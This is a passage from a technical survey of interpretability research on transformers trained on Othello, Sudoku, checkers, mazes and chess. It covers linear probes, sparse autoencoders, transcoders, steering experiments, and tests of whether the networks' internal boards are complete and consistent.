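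The flip detector is also slightly closer to the rules than the heuristic for A4 that Lin and colleagues traced, which ignores who owns the discs. But it relies on who placed each disc, which was enough in this game because the two white discs at the ends had kept their colour. It might fail if discs on the same line had been flipped earlier.

He and colleagues draw no general conclusions from such examples. The three contributions they describe account for only a small part of the layer 2 feature's activation. Most of the rest comes from other features with the same or similar meanings.

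To check the approximation for MLPs, they compared it with patching, which removes one earlier feature at a time and recomputes the MLP. For 180 MLP features from ten games, they listed the five most important contributors by each method. The two lists had about four contributors in common on average (shared contributors divided by all contributors on either list averaged 0.68). This comparison tests causes within a single MLP, so it does not show that the traced features change the predicted move.

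The approximation misses features that work by silencing a neuron, because a neuron whose gate is closed contributes nothing. The method could therefore miss the part of Lin and colleagues' rule for A4 that depends on silencing a neuron.

### Changing individual features

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) comes closer to testing what single features do. Zhang trained a six-layer transformer on 6×6 Othello games, along with sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe what the MLP computes. With any one of these sparse models inserted into the network, the network's accuracy on legal moves stayed within 0.33 percentage points of the original 99.62%.

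Zhang then fitted decision trees to predict when each feature is active, using about 700 yes/no facts about the game. In layer 0, trees reached an F1 score above 0.99 for 58.1% of the transcoder features they were fitted to. This share fell with each layer, to 1.8% in layer 5. Many of the layer 0 rules are very simple, such as "nobody has played on square 27". Zhang attributes much of the difficulty in predicting features to facts missing from the list, since more powerful classifiers using the same facts rarely did better.

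In six experiments, Zhang changed selected features during a run and measured the probability of moves that would be legal only if the altered feature were correct. Zhang also changed unrelated features for comparison, and concludes that the network uses the selected ones. But all six use the same 32-move game, and Zhang presents them as case studies. They don't outweigh Davis and colleagues' far larger set of chess interventions, in which autoencoder edits failed.

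Zhang trained the sparse models to preserve the network's predictions but did not require them to match the activations they replace. A transcoder could therefore produce the right moves through a different computation, and changing one of its features would show how the modified network works, which may differ from how the original does.

### Features on single squares in Maia-3

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-3, a transformer that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. Maia-3 receives the board as 64 tokens, one per square, so every feature has a separate activation on each square. In a network that takes game transcripts as input, a feature is active at a move or a character, and researchers have to work out which part of the board it concerns.

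The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on the MLPs of layers 3 and 4 in an earlier version of Maia-3. It differs from an ordinary transcoder in that a feature can contribute to later layers too. If $x_i$ is the input to the MLP in layer $i$, the features $a_i$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}_j$ are

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i x_i + b_i - \tau_i), \qquad \hat{y}_j = \sum_{i \le j} \big(D_{i \to j}\, a_i + c_{i \to j}\big),$$

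where $\tau_i$ holds a learned threshold for each feature and $D_{i \to j}$ its directions in layer $j$. Features from layer 3 thus help to predict both MLPs, and those from layer 4 only their own.

The transcoder has 8,192 features, in arbitrary order. Monroe and colleagues looked at the first 20 in each layer and described the squares where each was most active. One feature marks an opposing knight pinned by the player's bishop. Another marks squares from which the player's knight could give check, and a third marks an opposing king at risk of back-rank mate. The researchers could make sense of some features only when they saw which square was active, rather than just the whole position.

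They called six of the 38 features with published descriptions uninterpretable and a seventh only partly interpretable. That count is favourable, but some of the other descriptions are loose, such as "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option". The descriptions are also based on each feature's strongest activations, whereas its coverage score falls with every position where it is wrongly on or off. Maia-3 receives the pieces as input, so a feature for a knight on a certain square would not be a discovery. Features for pins and possible checks are more informative, since they depend on how several pieces stand relative to each other.

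Monroe and colleagues did not test whether switching any of these features on or off changes the moves Maia-3 predicts, and they call their interpretability results preliminary.

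## Board encodings under changed rules and in other games

Most of the Othello results so far come from one network design, trained on games with the standard rules. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) varied the design by training seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They tested each model for an encoding of the board, and also compared the models' board features and found them very similar. Comparing networks directly can show whether they arrived at the same encoding, while a probe compares a network with labels chosen by a researcher. The similarity does not show that the networks use these features, and some of it may come from the statistics of Othello games.

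### Othello with other rules

*MetaOthello* changes the game instead. It includes four variants on the same 8×8 board:

- Classic is ordinary Othello.
- NoMidFlip flips only the two outermost discs of an outflanked line, so it differs from Classic only when a move outflanks three or more discs in one direction.
- DelFlank starts with the discs spread out, allows moves next to any of the player's own discs, and removes outflanked discs instead of flipping them.
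- Iago has the rules of Classic but scrambles the tokens, so the token for C4 in one game might mean G7 in the other.

The networks have the same layers, heads and vector length as Othello-GPT. The researchers trained some of them on 20 million random games of one variant and others on 40 million games, half from each of two variants. Some variants allow more moves per turn than others, which makes error rates hard to compare, so the researchers used the score

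$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D(P \,\|\, Q)}{D(P \,\|\, U)}.$$

Here $P$ is the ideal set of probabilities for the next move, $Q$ is the network's prediction, $U$ gives every move the same probability, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A perfect network scores 1 and uniform guessing scores 0. All the networks scored between 0.98 and 1.00, and those trained on two variants did only slightly worse than those trained on one.

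The researchers then trained separate linear probes for the two games in each mixed network and compared the two probes' directions for each square and label. They also looked for the rotation that best aligned the two sets of directions. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so a perfect match would mean that the two encodings have the same shape.

| Game paired with Classic | Cosine similarity of directions | Similarity after the best rotation |
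|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | about 0.95 in early and late layers | at most about 0.05 higher |
| DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Shuffled directions, for comparison | about 0.03 | 0.68 |

The last row matters because a rotation in 512 dimensions is so flexible that it can make even unrelated directions look fairly similar.

The similarities before rotation help explain why editing with the other game's probe works almost as well as editing with the matching probe. For NoMidFlip, the directions are nearly the same. For DelFlank, they overlap only partly, but a large enough edit can make up for that.

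### One rotation for renamed moves

For Iago, the researchers used probes and also looked for a rotation of the whole residual stream. They ran the network trained on both Classic and Iago through matching games in the two notations and fitted a single rotation $\Omega$ to the pairs of activations, pooling all layers and all points in the game. Then they gave the network new Classic games, replaced the activations $x$ at one layer with $\Omega x$, and checked whether the output was correct for Iago.

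Without the rotation, $\alpha$ on the Iago moves was −2.9, far worse than guessing, because the network confidently predicts Classic tokens. Applying the rotation at any one of the first seven layers made $\alpha$ close to perfect. The same $\Omega$ therefore works throughout most of the network, and the later layers can continue the game in the other notation.

At the eighth and last layer, the rotation worked well for the first prediction but worse as the game went on. Only the output step follows that layer, so the rotation has to translate a finished prediction instead of a board the network is still processing. The researchers add that a rotation fitted to all layers may suit the last one less well.

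*MetaOthello* presents the rotation as evidence that the network learned an abstract structure independent of the tokens. But the similarity before rotation is only 0.03, so the network encodes the two boards in almost perpendicular directions. A network could learn Classic and Iago separately and still form two encodings of the same shape, since it would be solving the same problem twice. Fitting a rotation between a network trained only on Classic and one trained only on Iago would show how much of the match depends on learning the games together.

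An earlier experiment produced encodings that share directions as well as shape. In *mOthello* (2024), Hua, Yun and Pavlick trained networks on Othello games written in several "languages", which have the same rules but different tokens for the squares. They measured how well a probe trained on one language reads the board in another, without a rotation to align the two encodings. Accuracy rose with the number of "anchor" tokens, which mean the same square in both languages, and was almost perfect with four. A small overlap in vocabulary therefore seems to be enough to align the encodings.

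### Choosing between conflicting rules

Many transcripts are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. When a move outflanks three discs in a row, Classic flips all three, while NoMidFlip flips only the first and last. The game can continue for many moves before a player makes one that is legal on only one of the two boards.

Until then, the best prediction is a mixture. If $V_g$ is the set of legal moves in game $g$ after transcript $s$, the ideal probability of a move $x$ is

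$$P(x \mid s) = \sum_g P(g \mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[x \in V_g]}{|V_g|},$$

where $\mathbb{1}[x \in V_g]$ is 1 if the move is legal in that game and 0 otherwise. To predict well, the network needs both boards and an estimate of $P(g \mid s)$, the probability that it is seeing game $g$.

The network appears to keep one board encoding with local differences. The directions for "empty" are nearly identical in the two games, as expected, because neither game ever empties a square. The directions for discs differ more on squares where the two boards are more likely to differ. By layer 8 (counting from 1), the probability that the boards differ on a square accounts for 95% of the variation in how much the disc directions differ, up from 35% at layer 5.

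The estimate of which game is being played appears in the middle of the network. A linear probe for $P(g \mid s)$ on layers 1 to 4 does no better than one trained on the bare list of moves. From layer 5 onwards, it is about 90% accurate. At layer 5, adding the probe's NoMidFlip direction and subtracting its Classic direction makes the network favour NoMidFlip moves but hardly changes the encoded NoMidFlip board. The same edit has little effect at other layers.

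To find the components responsible, the researchers set each one's output to zero and measured how much the probe's margin for the correct game fell at layer 5. The margin fell by 3.97 when they zeroed the MLP in layer 4, by 1.58 for the attention heads in layer 5 and by 1.16 for the MLP in layer 5. One head accounted for nearly all of the attention heads' effect, with a drop of 1.77 compared with 0.17 for the next strongest.

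The layer 4 MLP seems to detect squares where the two games' boards differ. Its output along the direction that separates a square's correct label from its label in the other game averaged 2.16 on those squares and almost zero elsewhere. The layer 5 head then makes this information available to later layers.

They tested this circuit on ambiguous transcripts not used to find the steering directions. Among moves legal in only one of the games, Classic moves normally received 48% of the probability. Steering the whole circuit towards Classic raised this share to 68%, and steering it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Steering the second-strongest head in layer 5 had no effect. The circuit can therefore determine which rules the network applies, though steering it suppresses Classic moves much more than it promotes them.

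Removing the circuit lowers the probability on legal moves only slightly, from 99.9% to 96.4%. The probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rises about a hundredfold, but from 0.01% to just 1.15%. The choice between the games doesn't matter in most positions, so an average over ordinary games would barely reveal the circuit.

### Giving up one of the boards

A transcript rarely stays ambiguous between Classic and DelFlank for long. If each move is chosen uniformly at random from the set of legal moves $V_g$ in game $g$, the probability of a transcript is the product of $1/|V_g|$ over all its moves. DelFlank has many more legal games than Classic, so a transcript that is legal in both soon becomes much less likely under DelFlank. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, the researchers expect about 19,500 to still be legal in Classic at move 5, about 19 at move 10 and at most one after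 move 12.

On transcripts that remain legal in both games, probes at layer 5 read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only about 67%. This makes sense because tracking the DelFlank board would almost never help the model predict its training data.

Steering at layer 5 has no effect here. Steering at layers 2 and 3 shifts the predictions towards DelFlank, most strongly early in the game. At layer 2, it also raises the accuracy of the layer-5 DelFlank probe from 67.1% to 77.4%. The network apparently selects Classic early and computes the DelFlank board less fully. With NoMidFlip, it keeps both boards and selects between them later.

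The researchers trained each network only once, used one network size and always mixed two games in equal proportions. The particular layers and heads may well differ in another training run.

### Rows, columns and boxes in Sudoku

The rules of Othello refer to the contents of individual squares, so an encoding by square suits the game. In Sudoku, a player fills a 9×9 grid so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Whether a digit can go into an empty cell depends only on whether it is already in that cell's row, column or box.

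Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. Each training sequence lists the given digits and then the steps of the solution, including wrong guesses and their withdrawal. Each of the 729 combinations of cell and digit has its own token. On new puzzles, the network filled in 98.4% of cells correctly and solved 97.5% of grids completely.

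They trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the given digits:

| What the probes predict | Number of probes | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| The digit in a cell | 81 | about 80% |
| Whether a digit could go into a cell, if the cell is empty | 729 | 100% |
| Whether a digit is present in a row, column or box | 243 | 100% |

A small example shows how probes for the digit in each cell could fail on a network that tracks the puzzle perfectly well. Write R1C4 for the cell in row 1 and column 4, and take two grids that are identical except for the digit 5:

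| | Cells with a 5 | Rows with a 5 | Columns with a 5 | Boxes with a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | R1C1, R2C4 | 1, 2 | 1, 4 | top left, top middle |
| Grid B | R1C4, R2C1 | 1, 2 | 1, 4 | top left, top middle |

If a network stored only which digits are present in each row, column and box, its activations would be the same for both grids. No probe could then tell whether R1C1 holds a 5, however complicated the probe was. Yet the network would know where a 5 can still go. For a given cell and digit, let $r$, $c$ and $b$ be 1 if the digit is present in the row, column and box, and 0 otherwise. The digit is allowed in the empty cell exactly when

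$$r + c + b = 0,$$

which a linear probe can check with a threshold.

The example also shows that such an encoding leaves out whether a cell is full. In grid A, R1C1 is full and R1C4 is empty, and the network needs this information to avoid filling R1C1 again. It could get it from the earlier tokens, as Othello-GPT does for occupied squares, but none of the three sets of probes tests for it directly.

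The 80% doesn't prove a partial cell-by-cell encoding either. The digit in a filled cell must appear in that cell's row, column and box. When the grid is mostly empty, often only one digit appears in all three, so a probe can guess the cell's contents from the row, column and box information alone.

Since the probes for allowed digits are also perfect, one could still describe the encoding cell by cell. Kniazev and Fijalkow argue from the probe directions that it is organized by row, column and box. If the direction for each cell were the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one each for its row, column and box, two cells that share $k$ of these would have a cosine similarity of $k/3$. For the same digit, the measured similarities in layer 6 were almost zero for cells sharing none, about 0.33 for those sharing one and about 0.65 for those sharing two.

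### Testing the Sudoku encoding

Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the network's activations in 300 positions to make it act as if the digit it was about to place was already in the relevant row, column and box. They replaced the activations along the three corresponding directions with those from the position after the move. The planned move's score before the softmax averaged 16.8, and editing the middle of the network lowered it by about 25. The top prediction changed in more than 99% of cases, and about three quarters of the new predictions were valid placements on the original grid.

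Edits in the first layers, where the probes cannot yet reliably read the encoding, also changed the top prediction in at least 95% of cases, so the larger drop in the middle layers is better evidence than the changed predictions. The test is less strict than the one for Othello-GPT because it does not check whether the new predictions are right for the edited grid. For example, it does not check whether the digit also becomes less likely in the other cells of the same row, column and box, as it should.

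Experiments on individual attention heads strengthen the case. Some heads focus on particular rows, columns or boxes and lower the scores of digits already present there. When Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the output of each of three such heads with its average, the scores of illegal placements rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in the head's own region and fell slightly in a comparison region.

The final choice of a move does involve individual cells. The last MLP contains 91 neurons that each fire when only one digit remains possible in a particular cell, with one or two neurons for each of the 81 cells. Each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell about equally. This is enough because the correct digit already ranks first among them in 98.8% of cases. In 1,000 positions where two cells each had only one possible digit, replacing one cell's neurons with their average activation lowered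 the score of its correct digit by 11.4 and the probability by 0.59. The score for the other cell rose by 0.66.

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained one network on one type of puzzle, so it remains open how general this encoding is.

### Earlier work on checkers and mazes

Joshi, Sharma and Modi (*CheckersGPT*, 2024) trained character-level transformers on checkers transcripts, as Karvonen did for chess. The transcripts came from 22,607 human games and 16 million random ones. They used linear probes to classify each of the 32 playable squares as mine, yours or empty. The best accuracy was 86.6% for the eight-layer network trained on human games and 87.2% for the one trained on random games, compared with about 76% for a network with random weights.

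An accuracy of 87% leaves about four wrong squares per board, so the probes recover the board much less completely than in Othello or chess. The network trained on random games produced few legal moves, even though probes could read its board as well as the other network's. Joshi and colleagues did no interventions and regard their probe results as only a weak signal.

In the maze experiments, the input lists the connections between neighbouring cells in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and the network has to write out the path. Since every connection is given, the network only has to put them together to form the maze, which is easier than working out which discs flip in Othello.

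Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, used linear probes to read the walls of the whole maze from the activations at a single token, just before the path begins. In the best network, the probes were most accurate after the second layer. A smaller network, trained on mazes without forks, had no clear linear encoding of the walls, and some other networks performed well without one. In the best network, the encoding and the performance improved at about the same time in training, which they call "suggestive but incomplete" evidence that the network uses the encoding. They left intervention experiments to future work.

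Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after the first layer of two new networks and found features for individual connections in the maze. They then switched these features on and off to test whether they affected the networks' paths. Switching a feature on could make a network take a path through a connection that was not in its input. Switching features off to remove connections was less effective.

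One of the networks represented each connection with two features, one specific to that connection and one that was active for connections in general. Spies and colleagues think earlier edits with linear probes failed because a single probe direction would change both features. In this network, adding a connection through its specific feature worked in 35% of cases, even though the network failed when the longer list of connections was in its input. Removing connections never worked, but those tests started from mazes with more connections than the network could handle, so they are weak evidence about the features.

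These results contrast with those in chess, where autoencoder edits failed. Mazes may be easier for this method because attention heads in the first layer gather the two ends of each connection at the separator token that follows it. An autoencoder can therefore learn a connection from one token, whereas a chess piece's position may depend on several earlier moves.

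## How complete and consistent the internal board is

Probes recover almost the whole board from Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT, and edits to that board change the networks' moves. A network could pass both tests and still treat the same position differently depending on the order of the moves that led to it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests for this kind of inconsistency using only a network's outputs.

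### One position, two move orders

The tests build on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. For a board game, the theorem means that two transcripts lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same sequences of further legal moves.

The Othello transcripts C4 C3 D3 and D3 C3 C4 reach the same position. In both, D4 turns black, then white, then black again. Black ends with C4, D3, D4, D5 and E4, White has C3 and E5, and it is White's move. White can play only C5 or E3, and any continuation that is legal after one transcript is legal after the other.

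Vafa and colleagues' compression test checks whether a network accepts the same continuations after two transcripts that lead to the same position. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the network after one transcript, each running to the end of the game, and check whether the network also accepts them after the other. The pair scores 1 if the network accepts all of them and 0 otherwise.

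Suppose a network gives E3 a probability of 40% after C4 C3 D3 but only 0.5% after D3 C3 C4, which leads to the same board. It will almost certainly fail the compression test. But it would pass a test that checks only its top prediction, because that is C5 both times, which is legal.

The distinction test uses transcripts that lead to different boards. After C4 C3 F5, for example, White can play B4, C5, D6, F4 or F6. E3 is legal on the earlier board but not on this one, so it separates the two. C5 is legal on both, so a continuation that starts with C5 separates them only if one of its later moves is legal on just one board.

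Let $D$ be the set of continuations that are legal on the first board but not on the second, and let $B$ contain only the shortest of these, which stop at the first move that separates the boards. Let $D_m$ and $B_m$ be the corresponding sets for what the network accepts. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap D_m|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D|}{|B_m|}.$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the network respects, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

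Vafa and colleagues explain the need for long continuations with a simplified Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns rarely fill up. Its recall is zero because it accepts the same continuations in every state.

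### Othello-GPT after unexpected moves

Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to Li and colleagues' two Othello networks, with 1,000 samples per test.

| Network | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games is nearly as consistent as the rules. The compression test used boards that at least two of 1,000 simulated random games had reached. Random games diverge quickly, so these boards must come mostly from the opening, although the continuations from them cover the rest of the game.

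The championship network's score of zero probably exaggerates its inconsistency. Its test boards also came from random games, which look unlike championship play. Whether a move passes the 1% threshold depends on its quality as well as its legality, because a network that predicts strong players should give many legal but bad moves a probability below 1%. Each pair is tested on thirty continuations of about 50 moves, which gives about 1,500 chances to fall below the threshold. If the risk were one in a thousand per move, more than three quarters of the pairs would fail.

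Another of their experiments avoids these problems by counting only illegal moves. The network plays out a game, but the researchers replace each of its moves with some probability, using either a random legal move or the legal move to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives the share of games in which the network made no illegal move.

| Chance of replacing a move | Championship network, random replacement | Championship network, least likely move | Random-game network, random replacement | Random-game network, least likely move |
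|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 25% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With a 1% chance of replacement per move, about 55% of 60-move games have no replacements. The championship network therefore completed only about a quarter of the games with at least one replacement.

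The model's perfect score without replacements seems inconsistent with Li and colleagues' finding that 5.17% of its top predictions are illegal. At that rate, only about 4% of 60-move games would be free of illegal moves. But Li and colleagues tested it on games between other players, whereas here it chose the moves for both sides and could stay with familiar sequences.

Vafa and colleagues write that earlier tests rate the two Othello networks as similar. Li and colleagues' error rates had already suggested a large difference between them, but did not show how quickly the championship network fails once a game becomes unfamiliar.

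### Too few games or too little variety

The championship network was trained on about 140,000 games and the other on 20 million, and the games also differ in style of play. The championship network may have had too few games to learn the rules, or strong players may reach too few kinds of position.

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment, on taxi routes in Manhattan, suggests that more varied training data helps. They trained networks to predict turn-by-turn directions, using shortest routes, shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths, or random walks. The dataset with changed street lengths had 31 million routes, more than ten times as many as the one with plain shortest routes, but distinction recall rose only from 0.20 to 0.24 and compression fell from 0.10 to 0.05. With 91 million random walks, distinction recall was 1.00 and compression was 0.50.

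Chess-GPT is evidence that the size of the training set matters too. It also learned from human games, but from 16 million of them, and its moves are nearly always legal and change when its internal board is edited. Memorised games do not explain this, because none of the 100 Chess-GPT games that Karvonen sampled matched a training game beyond the tenth turn. But Karvonen did not run the compression or distinction tests, so Chess-GPT may still treat different move orders inconsistently.

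In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) compared training sets more systematically. They trained 12-layer transformers on chess games in UCI notation and had each network play Black, always choosing its top prediction. They call a network sound if this choice is legal after every legal transcript, so a single illegal reply disproves soundness. The table shows how often a game included an illegal move by Black.

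| Training games | Number of games | White plays random legal moves | White plays the legal move the network rates highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 500,000 | 95.4% | 41.9% |
| Random | 2 million | 85.4% | 40.8% |
| Random | 10 million | 67.3% | 17.2% |
| High-quality games | 500,000 | 82.3% | 51.3% |
| Stockfish against engines of varying strength | 8 million | 14.9% | 19.0% |
| Human games from Lichess | 16 million | 10.7% | 28.7% |

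These rates are per game, so the error rate per move can still be very low. A network whose moves are legal 99.8% of the time would make an illegal move in about 9% of games if it made 45 moves in each.

More training games clearly help. Among the networks trained on random play, which differ only in the number of training games, the failure rate against random moves falls from 95% to 67% as that number grows. With 500,000 games each, the network trained on high-quality play failed less often than the one trained on random play when White moved at random (82% against 95%), but more often when White played the moves the network rates highest (51% against 42%). Neither kind of game is therefore clearly the better source of board knowledge at equal size. The benefit of more games suggests that the championship network fails largely because its training set is small.

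The comparison between random and strategic games is also not entirely fair. A network that has learned to play well may checkmate a random opponent quickly, leaving it fewer chances to make an illegal move. This would explain why the Lichess network failed in more games when White played the moves the network rates highest than when White moved at random. An Othello network trained on 140,000 random games would be a more direct test, since its training set would be the same size as the championship network's and differ only in the style of play.

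Balogh and Jelasity also trained networks to predict the whole set of legal moves at each step, instead of the one move a player chose. Against random moves, this raised the Lichess network's failure rate from 10.7% to 91.4%. Such a network no longer tends to play good moves, so its games may last longer and become stranger. But the rate also rose from 67.3% to 87.4% for the network trained on 10 million random games, whose playing style should have changed much less.

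None of the networks were sound, meaning that each could be made to play an illegal move. In the most effective attack on the networks trained on random games, White picked the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. The network then played an illegal move in at least 97% of games.

White can also choose the move that makes a probe's reading of the board least accurate. If the network relied on that board, its replies should often be illegal. Against the networks trained to predict the next move in random games, this attack succeeded in 54% to 89% of games, less often than random moves did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board the probes find plays no causal role in most of their networks.

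The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because the probes read the last layer. In Chess-GPT, editing the board after the last layer also had almost no effect, while editing it three layers earlier worked well. The networks may use a board in their middle layers that a last-layer probe describes poorly. The attack also rewards errors anywhere on the board, including on squares that do not affect the next move.

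### Illegal moves in Othello-GPT's activations

Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games with the Othello-GPT trained on random games, sampling each move from the network's own probabilities. In 885 of them, every move was legal. Sampling produces more errors than always taking the top prediction, because even a well-trained network assigns a little probability to illegal moves.

Their main figure shows the probability of an illegal move rising during the game to 7.1% at move 58. The caption describes this as a probability for the next move, but according to the appendix it is cumulative. If $p(t)$ is the total probability on illegal moves at move $t$, the curve shows the average of

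$$1 - \prod_{t' \le t} \big(1 - p(t')\big)$$

over games that are still legal at that point. A value of 7.1% after 58 moves corresponds to roughly 0.13% per move. Since the cumulative probability can only grow within a game, the rise does not by itself show that the network becomes less reliable late in the game. The 7.1% is lower than the 11.5% of games with an illegal move partly because games leave the average once they contain one, and those are probably the games in which the network was least certain.

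Researchers created illegal examples for their linear probes by replacing one move in a legal transcript with an illegal one. The probe that classified moves as legal or illegal reached 89% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.94. The probe that also had to identify which of three kinds of rule violation had occurred was 78% accurate.

Moves onto occupied squares were the hardest to identify, with an F1 score of 0.64. This is surprising, because occupied squares are the easiest part of the board to read. It may be because the probe reads the activations after the network has processed the illegal move. The move itself makes the square count as occupied, so the activations may no longer show clearly that it was occupied before.

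Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations $z_t$ after layer 5 move from one turn to the next, and compares this step with the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at the same point in 2,000 legal games:

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert_2, \qquad g_t = -\frac{d_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

A shorter step than usual gives a higher $g_t$. The detector's score for move $t$ is the average of $g$ over that move and the next three, minus the average over the four moves before it, multiplied by a constant.

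| Comparison with legal moves | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All illegal moves | 0.68 |
| Moves that outflank nothing | 0.76 |
| Moves onto an occupied square | 0.60 |
| All illegal moves, using the features of a gated sparse autoencoder | 0.75 |

An AUROC of 0.68 is well above chance but too low for practical use. At its best threshold, the detector caught 66% of the illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of the legal ones. Only 0.13% of the network's own moves are illegal. If the detector worked equally well on those, fewer than one in 300 flagged moves would be illegal.

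The detector may also be picking up the consequences of an illegal move. Its score includes the three following turns. When the researchers replaced a move, they kept the original game's later moves, some of which may have been illegal on the changed board.

They did not test whether the network uses any of this information. They leave open whether shifting its activations towards a type of violation would make it play an illegal move of that type.

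### Networks trained to output the chess position

The experiments so far infer a board from predicted moves or from activations. Walker and Lyons instead train networks to output the chess position itself after every move. Their benchmark, CHESS-WORLD-MODEL, contains 10 million human games from Lichess. Each position has 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for the side to move, castling, en passant and the two move counters. A prediction counts as correct only if all 75 labels are correct. The results show how well different network designs can learn to track a board, but not whether they would learn this from predicting moves.

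The benchmark compares a transformer with three recurrent networks (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet). A recurrent network updates a hidden state with each move, while a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to work out the board. With two layers and about 8 million parameters, the recurrent networks got 96.6% to 99.1% of positions in new human games exactly right, compared with 74.4% for the transformer.

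This gap disappears on human games for networks with six layers and 35 to 43 million parameters. To see whether the networks had learned the rules or just the patterns of human play, Walker and Lyons also tested them on random legal games, both at full length and cut to the lengths of the human games.

| Six-layer network | Human games | Random games, human length | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|
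| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% |

For games of equal length, the transformer's error rate is about 65 times as high on random games as on human ones. Every move in the random games also occurs somewhere in the training set, so unfamiliar moves cannot be the cause. Training on a narrow range of play therefore limits what a network learns, even with millions of games and the correct position given after each move. The limit is much milder than in the Othello championship network, which fits the view that the championship network's problems came mostly from its small training set.

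Memorised positions do not explain the near-perfect results on human games. About 17% of the move sequences in the human test games also occur in the training games, but when these are excluded, accuracy is still between 99.95% and 99.98% for three of the networks and 99.93% for SLiCE.

Full-length random games average 328 plies, compared with 69 for the human games. The transformer gets 99.99% of positions entirely right in roughly the first 20 plies, 38% around ply 330, and none beyond ply 500. Even then, 93% of its individual labels are correct, so a per-label score would almost completely hide the failure.

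Errors in the move counters account for part of this decline. Gated DeltaNet scores 61% on full-length random games largely because it gets the counters right only 66% of the time, compared with 87% for all 64 squares together. The human training games rarely last long enough for a network to learn such high counts.

### Scoring a board by the moves it allows

A board with one wrong square can be almost right or useless. If a predicted chess position matches the true one except for a missing king, more than 98% of its squares are correct, but the game cannot continue normally. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, therefore score a predicted board $\tilde S$ by comparing its legal continuations with those of the true board $S$:

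$$p_m = \Pr_{s \sim \tilde S}\big[s \text{ is legal from } S\big], \qquad r_m = \Pr_{s \sim S}\big[s \text{ is legal from } \tilde S\big].$$

Here $s$ is a sequence of $m$ moves, each chosen at random from the legal moves on the board named in the subscript. A low $p_m$ means that the predicted board allows moves that the true one forbids, and a low $r_m$ means the reverse. Both measures apply the idea behind Vafa and colleagues' tests to a board that a model has written out.

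The scores shrink quickly as $m$ grows. If a fraction $p$ of the moves is legal at each step, $p_m$ is $p^m$, and for long sequences nearly every random sample contains an illegal move. Harang and colleagues therefore estimate the fraction of legal moves at each step separately, using only sequences that have been legal so far, and multiply the results.

They used this score to test GPT-4o, a general language model from 2024, on 10,000 human games from Lichess. The prompt gave the moves in PGN and asked for the position as a FEN string. With $m = 4$, the average $p_m$ fell from about 0.6 after 5 moves to 0.015 after 50. These averages correspond to about 88% and 35% of moves being legal at each step. For comparison, random boards after 5 moves score about 0.0008.

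A model that writes out the wrong board may still track the game well enough to continue it. Harang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's next moves almost always remained legal, and they warn that the prompt's wording can strongly affect the board the model writes out. Their result therefore describes how well GPT-4o could write down a position with 2024-style prompts and is a poor guide to the stronger models released since.

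Cooper's PGN2FEN benchmark (2025) uses the same task of turning a list of moves into a FEN string. *ChessQA* (2025) cites it as evidence that language models have trouble reconstructing positions after long games. Results from play are harder to interpret because a model may not need to track the board. In *LLM Chess* (2025), for example, a model can request the current board and a list of legal moves before each turn.

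## Estimates of player skill

Strong and weak players often choose different moves in the same position, so a network can predict human games better by estimating the players' skill as well as tracking the board. Chess-GPT has to infer skill from the moves because its transcripts contain no ratings.

### Ratings and human moves

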